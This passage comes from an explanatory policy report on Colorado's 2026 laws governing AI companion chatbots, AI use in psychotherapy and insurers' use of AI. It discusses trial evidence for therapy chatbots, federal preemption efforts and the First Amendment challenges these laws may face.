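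The agency is already trying that approach with Limbic. A federal pilot lets the company offer Unpacked, an AI voice that conducts 20-minute therapy sessions by phone, to people on Medicare with depression or anxiety. The FDA has agreed not to enforce its usual requirements while Limbic collects data. Clinicians review the sessions, receive immediate safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, as well as frail people over 80.

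A therapist who supervised Unpacked for a client in Colorado without joining the sessions live would probably break the state's therapy law, because it doesn't exempt products that treat mental health disorders. The separate payment ban doesn't mention Medicare, so it wouldn't stop Medicare from paying for the same sessions.

### When the alternative is no care

Colorado's legislators compared chatbots with therapists, but many people can't get a therapist. In the Colorado Health Institute's 2019 survey, more than one in eight residents said they had gone without needed mental health care in the previous year. That figure predates the pandemic and ChatGPT, so it is only a rough guide to current need. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

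Even people who find a therapist may not be able to pay. At $150 a session, for example, weekly therapy costs $7,800 a year. A chatbot can be much cheaper, and it doesn't have a waiting list or office hours. Therabot's users often wrote to it in the middle of the night.

The comparison with a waiting list is relevant to someone who would otherwise get no treatment, because she needs to know whether Therabot is better than waiting, not whether it is as good as a therapist. About three-quarters of its users in the trial weren't getting any other treatment, but they still had staff watching for emergencies.

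But she can't download Therabot. It was available only in approved research studies in August 2026, and Heinz couldn't say whether or when it would reach the market, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). The products she can use are mostly general assistants and wellness apps, which may have neither Therabot's training nor its staff, so results from a supervised trial are a poor reason to use one unsupervised.

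An unproven chatbot can also do harm by delaying better care. A man with severe depression might feel slightly better after each conversation and postpone seeing a doctor who could prescribe medication. In ISRCTN, a register of clinical trials, the Kai researchers hypothesized that people who improved through Kai would feel less need for traditional therapy. That would be good for students who had recovered, but not for those who still needed treatment.

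Whether a chatbot helps overall depends on what its users would otherwise do. Suppose that 20% of people recover without care, 30% with a chatbot and 50% with a therapist. The chatbot would then add 10 recoveries for every 100 users who had no other option, but there would be 20 fewer for every 100 who gave up a therapist for it. If more than a third of users would otherwise have seen a therapist, the chatbot would reduce total recoveries. These percentages are invented, but a trial could estimate the real ones by asking participants what other care they sought and following those who stopped looking.

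### What evidence would justify changing Colorado's rules?

Legislators could reasonably loosen the live-participation rule before anyone proves that a chatbot is safe alone. They need to know whether a therapist who reviews sessions and responds quickly to alerts protects clients as well as one who takes part live. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning clients to one of these two arrangements or to a therapist without AI. They would need to track missed crises, hospital visits and worsening symptoms as well as average improvement, preferably for a year.

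Such a trial would have to be much larger than Therabot's. If none of 106 users came to serious harm, the true risk could still be almost 3%. Ruling out a risk above one in 1,000 with the usual 95% confidence would take about 3,000 users, none of whom came to serious harm. The therapy law's research exemption lets Colorado therapists help with such a trial.

A trial should also compare a purpose-built product with a general assistant, because many people already use one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) piloted this design in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. A larger trial with human monitoring would show whether the specialised product is worth paying for.

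Exempting a product from the payment ban should require a somewhat different test, because insurers and Medicaid would be spending money that could pay for human care. The product should have to improve patients' health for at least several months, in trials that its maker doesn't control, and cost less than care of similar benefit. It would also be sensible to require FDA authorisation for the patient's condition. The Colorado General Assembly would have to amend the ban to allow payment for such a product. An exception for authorised products that a clinician monitors would let the state pay for proven treatment without paying for unproven apps. Any exception should start with adults who have mild or moderate symptoms, since the trials so far have mostly tested chatbots on them.

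## Could federal action or a lawsuit stop these laws?

Congress could override parts of all three laws, and so could a federal agency if Congress had given it the power. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws can't do so by itself. A free speech lawsuit may be a more serious threat to the chatbot law than federal action, and the rule on emotional dependence is the part a court is most likely to strike down.

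### Why an executive order doesn't cancel a state law

Preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, comes from the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution. Congress can preempt state law openly by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. A court can also find a conflict with state law when the statute doesn't mention one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act*, one test is whether it is physically impossible to obey both laws. Another is whether the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

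An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies. It can't override a state law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, and no act of Congress lets a president set aside state AI rules. A federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress authorised the agency to issue it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that agencies can't set aside state AI rules, but that is too broad as a general rule.

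### What Trump's order directs agencies to do

The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the text of Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and gives four agencies work to do against state laws that conflict with it:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court.
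- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and deny some broadband money to the states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

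The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's general AI law of 2024. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, 2026, before Colorado had enacted any of the three newer laws, so a list published on time would need an update to include them. The list must also include laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The closest matches in Colorado are the annual reports required of chatbot operators and the descriptions that insurers must give state agencies.

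The order directs two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress but forbids them to propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. This is the order's only exception for child safety, and it doesn't apply to the task force, which could still sue over HB26-1263. It also wouldn't protect everything Colorado passed, because the chatbot law's AI notice and crisis protocol cover adults too, and the insurance and therapy laws aren't mainly about children.

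The FTC proposed its statement in 2026 and took comments until July 31. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would pursue AI companies that distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed objectives. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the proposal names SB26-189, Colorado's revised general law, and that complying with a state law would not be a defence. EPIC (2026) told the FTC that it was false to suggest that obeying state AI laws could cause companies to break the federal ban.

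Even in final form, the statement would only describe how the FTC reads an existing statute, and a court would decide whether that reading was right. The theory also fits the chatbot law poorly, because telling users that a chatbot is AI doesn't deceive them, and an operator that blocks sexual role play for teenagers can tell users that it does so.

### The lawsuit over Colorado's general AI law

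The AI company xAI asked a federal court in April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 law, SB24-205, according to Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026). The company argued that the law violated developers' freedom of speech by making them build the state's views on diversity into their products. On April 24 the federal government moved to join the suit, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). The Justice Department alleged that the law violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended racial and sex disparities but allowed some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This was the Trump administration's first court challenge to a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

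Within days, Attorney General Weiser agreed not to enforce the law while legislators considered replacing it, and they replaced it in May. A challenge to a repealed law usually becomes moot, so xAI would have to redirect its claims at the replacement, SB26-189, to continue the case. A ruling on either version would have little effect on the three narrower laws, because the chatbot and therapy laws have no rules on algorithmic discrimination and the insurance law mostly refers to bans that already existed. But the case showed that a company can get enforcement paused before a judge rules.

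The news reports and law-firm notes on the three narrower laws mention no lawsuit against any of them, though only a search of court records could rule one out.

### What has Congress proposed?

Congress had not set a national AI standard by early December 2026. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that November's midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a national standard. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, has to start again.

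Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If the bill covered only development, most of Colorado's duties would remain in force, since they fall on companies and professionals that offer, use or advertise AI. A chatbot operator might still argue that it can't prevent simulated emotional dependence without retraining its model, and that retraining is development. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on how Congress defined "development".

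A political deal could displace more. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for federal laws on children's online safety and age verification. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, was working with the White House on a package that could block or replace some state AI laws, according to *Kids safety package wins House approval*. The insurance and therapy laws would be especially vulnerable, because negotiators focused on children might not think to preserve rules on adults' health care.

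The House passed a narrower bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29. It would require online platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children and would require parental controls for chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The package that advanced in March also included the SAFE BOTs Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, suggest a break after three hours and not pose as licensed professionals, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026).

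The Congressional Research Service calls the KIDS Act a "federal floor" that would override state laws only where they conflict with it. Colorado could keep its rules on age estimates, annual reports and emotional dependence, because an operator can follow both those and the federal rules. In their final changes, House negotiators removed a requirement that platforms' policies take technical feasibility into account, an idea critics had attacked in Colorado's HB26-1263.

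Senators still objected to the bill's wording on state law. Critics said the wording would make it harder to sue social media companies over their designs, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the compromise, said he meant it to protect stronger state laws. If courts also applied such a limit on lawsuits to chatbots, it could hurt Colorado families more than any overlap between the federal bill and HB26-1263, because families have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence.

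The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It would make AI companies add privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that would let parents manage a child's chatbot use (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). A separate bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted comes closer to Colorado's law. It would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, 2026, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*).

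| Federal measure | Stage | What it could displace in the chatbot law | What it could displace in the other two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | In force since December 2025 | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Released in June 2026 | Little, unless "development" includes retraining a model to comply | Little |
| KIDS Act | Passed the House on June 29, 2026 | Only rules that conflict with it | Probably nothing |
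| Senate committee's package | Approved on August 5, 2026 | Possibly the rules on parental tools, depending on the final text | Probably nothing |
| White House bargain | Under negotiation in June 2026 | Possibly the duties to adults, and more if the deal set a single national rule for children | Possibly most of both |

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The First Amendment matters here only if a chatbot's output counts as speech, or if people have a right to receive it. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that the bot's output was speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive information. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

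Colorado could cite that ruling but would be unwise to rely on it. The U.S. Supreme Court has treated video games as speech since *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and a company's choices about how its chatbot talks seem at least as expressive as a game designer's choices.

If the output is speech, whether a law is constitutional depends largely on the kind of rule it imposes. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, a March 2026 decision about talk therapy in Colorado, the Supreme Court restated that laws regulating speech because of its content are presumed unconstitutional. To defend such a law, the state must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny.

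### Making operators disclose information

An operator could object that the AI notice forces the state's message into a private conversation, even when the user already knows she is talking to software. Colorado has a strong answer because states may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, an exception that *Chiles* left in place. Nobody disputes that ChatGPT is AI, and a crisis hotline's number is just as factual. A line of text at the edge of the screen would also leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

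The state lost a related case in November 2025, when a federal judge in Denver blocked a Colorado law that would have made social media companies warn minors about the effects of using their platforms. Scientists disagree about those effects, so that requirement was easier to challenge than a required notice that a chatbot isn't human.

The annual reporting requirement is more vulnerable to a lawsuit. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Colorado can argue that it asks for counts and safety procedures, not a company's opinions on controversial speech. That argument is strong for the number of crisis referrals, but it would be weaker if the final rules make operators publish judgments about which conversations were harmful.

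### Limiting what a chatbot may tell a minor

Much of Colorado's rule on sexual content has firm legal support. Under *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), states can restrict minors' access to some sexual material that adults have a right to see. An operator could still argue that "sexually explicit" covers more than *Ginsberg* allows, such as a love scene in a serious novel.

The rule on emotional dependence is harder to defend because it restricts replies based on what they express, and it may favour one viewpoint. For example, a chatbot may tell a lonely girl that her parents would want to know how she feels, but the operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from saying that they will never understand her. The Court in *Chiles* called viewpoint discrimination an especially "egregious" form of content regulation.

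The state would probably argue that it regulates the design of a product, not ideas. NetChoice, a trade group that often sues over state internet laws, says *Chiles* defeats that argument because the Court refused to let Colorado classify a counsellor's words as conduct by calling them treatment. NetChoice overstates the decision's reach, because *Chiles* involved a human speaker who wanted to express a particular view, while nobody at a chatbot company chooses to tell a particular child to avoid her parents. Still, the rule requires the company to change its chatbot's responses.

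Colorado might also argue that the rule survives strict scrutiny. Courts accept that protecting children is a compelling interest, and the rule applies only to known minors and requires only reasonable measures. Proving causation would be harder. In *Brown*, California lost partly because its studies showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression. Colorado has damaging chat logs and some experimental evidence that design affects adults' attachment, but no study showing that simulated dependence leads teenagers to harm themselves.

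A challenger would also point to alternatives that restrict less speech. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards over content restrictions. The state could answer that parental controls don't help a child whose parents have never heard of the app, as was true of Juliana Peralta's parents.

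An operator could also argue that the law is too vague, because it doesn't define "emotional dependence" and so doesn't make clear which replies are unlawful. Detailed final rules would help the state answer that argument. The ban on claiming to be human is the easiest part of the rule to defend, since the claim is false and can mislead a child. If a court struck down the rest of the rule, the law's other duties would probably survive, because Colorado courts can usually remove an invalid provision and keep whatever works without it.

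### Making adults go through age checks

In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The 6–3 majority in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* held that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, so Texas didn't have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Texas had to show only that the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

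The decision helps Colorado, but Texas's law applies only to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Most of what people read on ChatGPT is lawful for a 15-year-old, so an adult could object that Colorado makes her prove her age before she can talk freely about her divorce. She might also lose her anonymity. Mullin (2026) made a related objection to a federal chatbot bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In an earlier post quoted by Roll Call, Mullin warned that platforms liable for what happens to teenagers will collect more information about everyone's age.

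Colorado's best reply is that its law demands less from adults than the Texas law does. Operators only have to estimate age, and they can let an adult who refuses a check keep using the chatbot with the teenage restrictions, which mostly affect sexual content and emotional role play. The state's position would be weaker if operators responded to the law by blocking large parts of ordinary conversation for anyone they hadn't verified.

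### The therapy law after *Chiles v. Salazar*

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's 2019 ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to her work, which consists only of talking. The law let her support a young client's gender transition but not help one who wanted to change his sexual orientation. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this was viewpoint discrimination and sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test. The lone dissenter, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, warned that the decision could undermine states' power to regulate medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026).

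HB26-1195 doesn't favour any view. Therapists may tell clients whatever they could before, and the state can argue that the law only restricts them from handing the conversation to AI. The Court also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and requiring a human therapist is close to that. But the Court noted that the first state law licensing counsellors dates only from 1976, too recent to count as a long tradition.

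A therapist could reply that the law still treats conversations differently based on their content. Her overnight chatbot may ask a client to rate his mood but may not treat his panic disorder, though it would do both through words. If a court agreed and applied strict scrutiny, the state would have to justify requiring a therapist to take part in real time. She could cite the supervised trials of Therabot and Kai to argue that a rule allowing close monitoring instead would restrict less speech. Colorado has no evidence that such a rule would protect clients less well.

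The requirement to get written consent for recording a session is much safer from legal challenge. In *Chiles*, the Court distinguished informed-consent laws because they regulate speech connected with separate physical conduct and usually require only undisputed facts. Recording a session is conduct separate from talking. The general notice about AI is easier to challenge because therapists must give it to new clients even if they never use AI.

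The restrictions on product claims mostly concern advertising, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A company whose chatbot had passed good clinical trials might argue that "AI psychotherapy" is an accurate description. Colorado could answer that its statute defines psychotherapy as taking place in a professional relationship, so the phrase misleads people about what they are buying. The company could reasonably respond by citing the Court's warning in *Chiles* against regulating speech through "mere labels", at least where its advertisement says clearly that no human is involved.

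The insurance law is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it regulates how carriers decide whether to pay, and the descriptions they file with the state are factual accounts of their own procedures. Federal benefits law limits it far more than the First Amendment does.

### How soon would a company have to sue?

An operator doesn't have to break the chatbot law before challenging it. Chiles could sue because she faced a credible threat of enforcement, and Colorado's refusal to rule out action against her counted in her favour. Weiser's promise to focus on the worst violations might make the threat look smaller, but it doesn't rule out enforcement against any operator.

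Waiting to sue can hurt a company's chances of getting a law blocked quickly, though. Minnesota passed a law in 2026 against AI tools that create fake nude images, and xAI asked a federal court to block it on July 29, three days before it took effect. The judge refused emergency relief that week and a longer injunction in September, mainly because the company had waited about three months, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed. Polis signed HB26-1263 on May 29, so an operator that asks a Colorado judge for emergency relief in late December will have waited nearly seven months. It could say it was waiting for the attorney general to finish the rules. That would be a fair reason to delay a challenge to the details of age estimation, but a poor reason to delay a challenge to the text of the statute.
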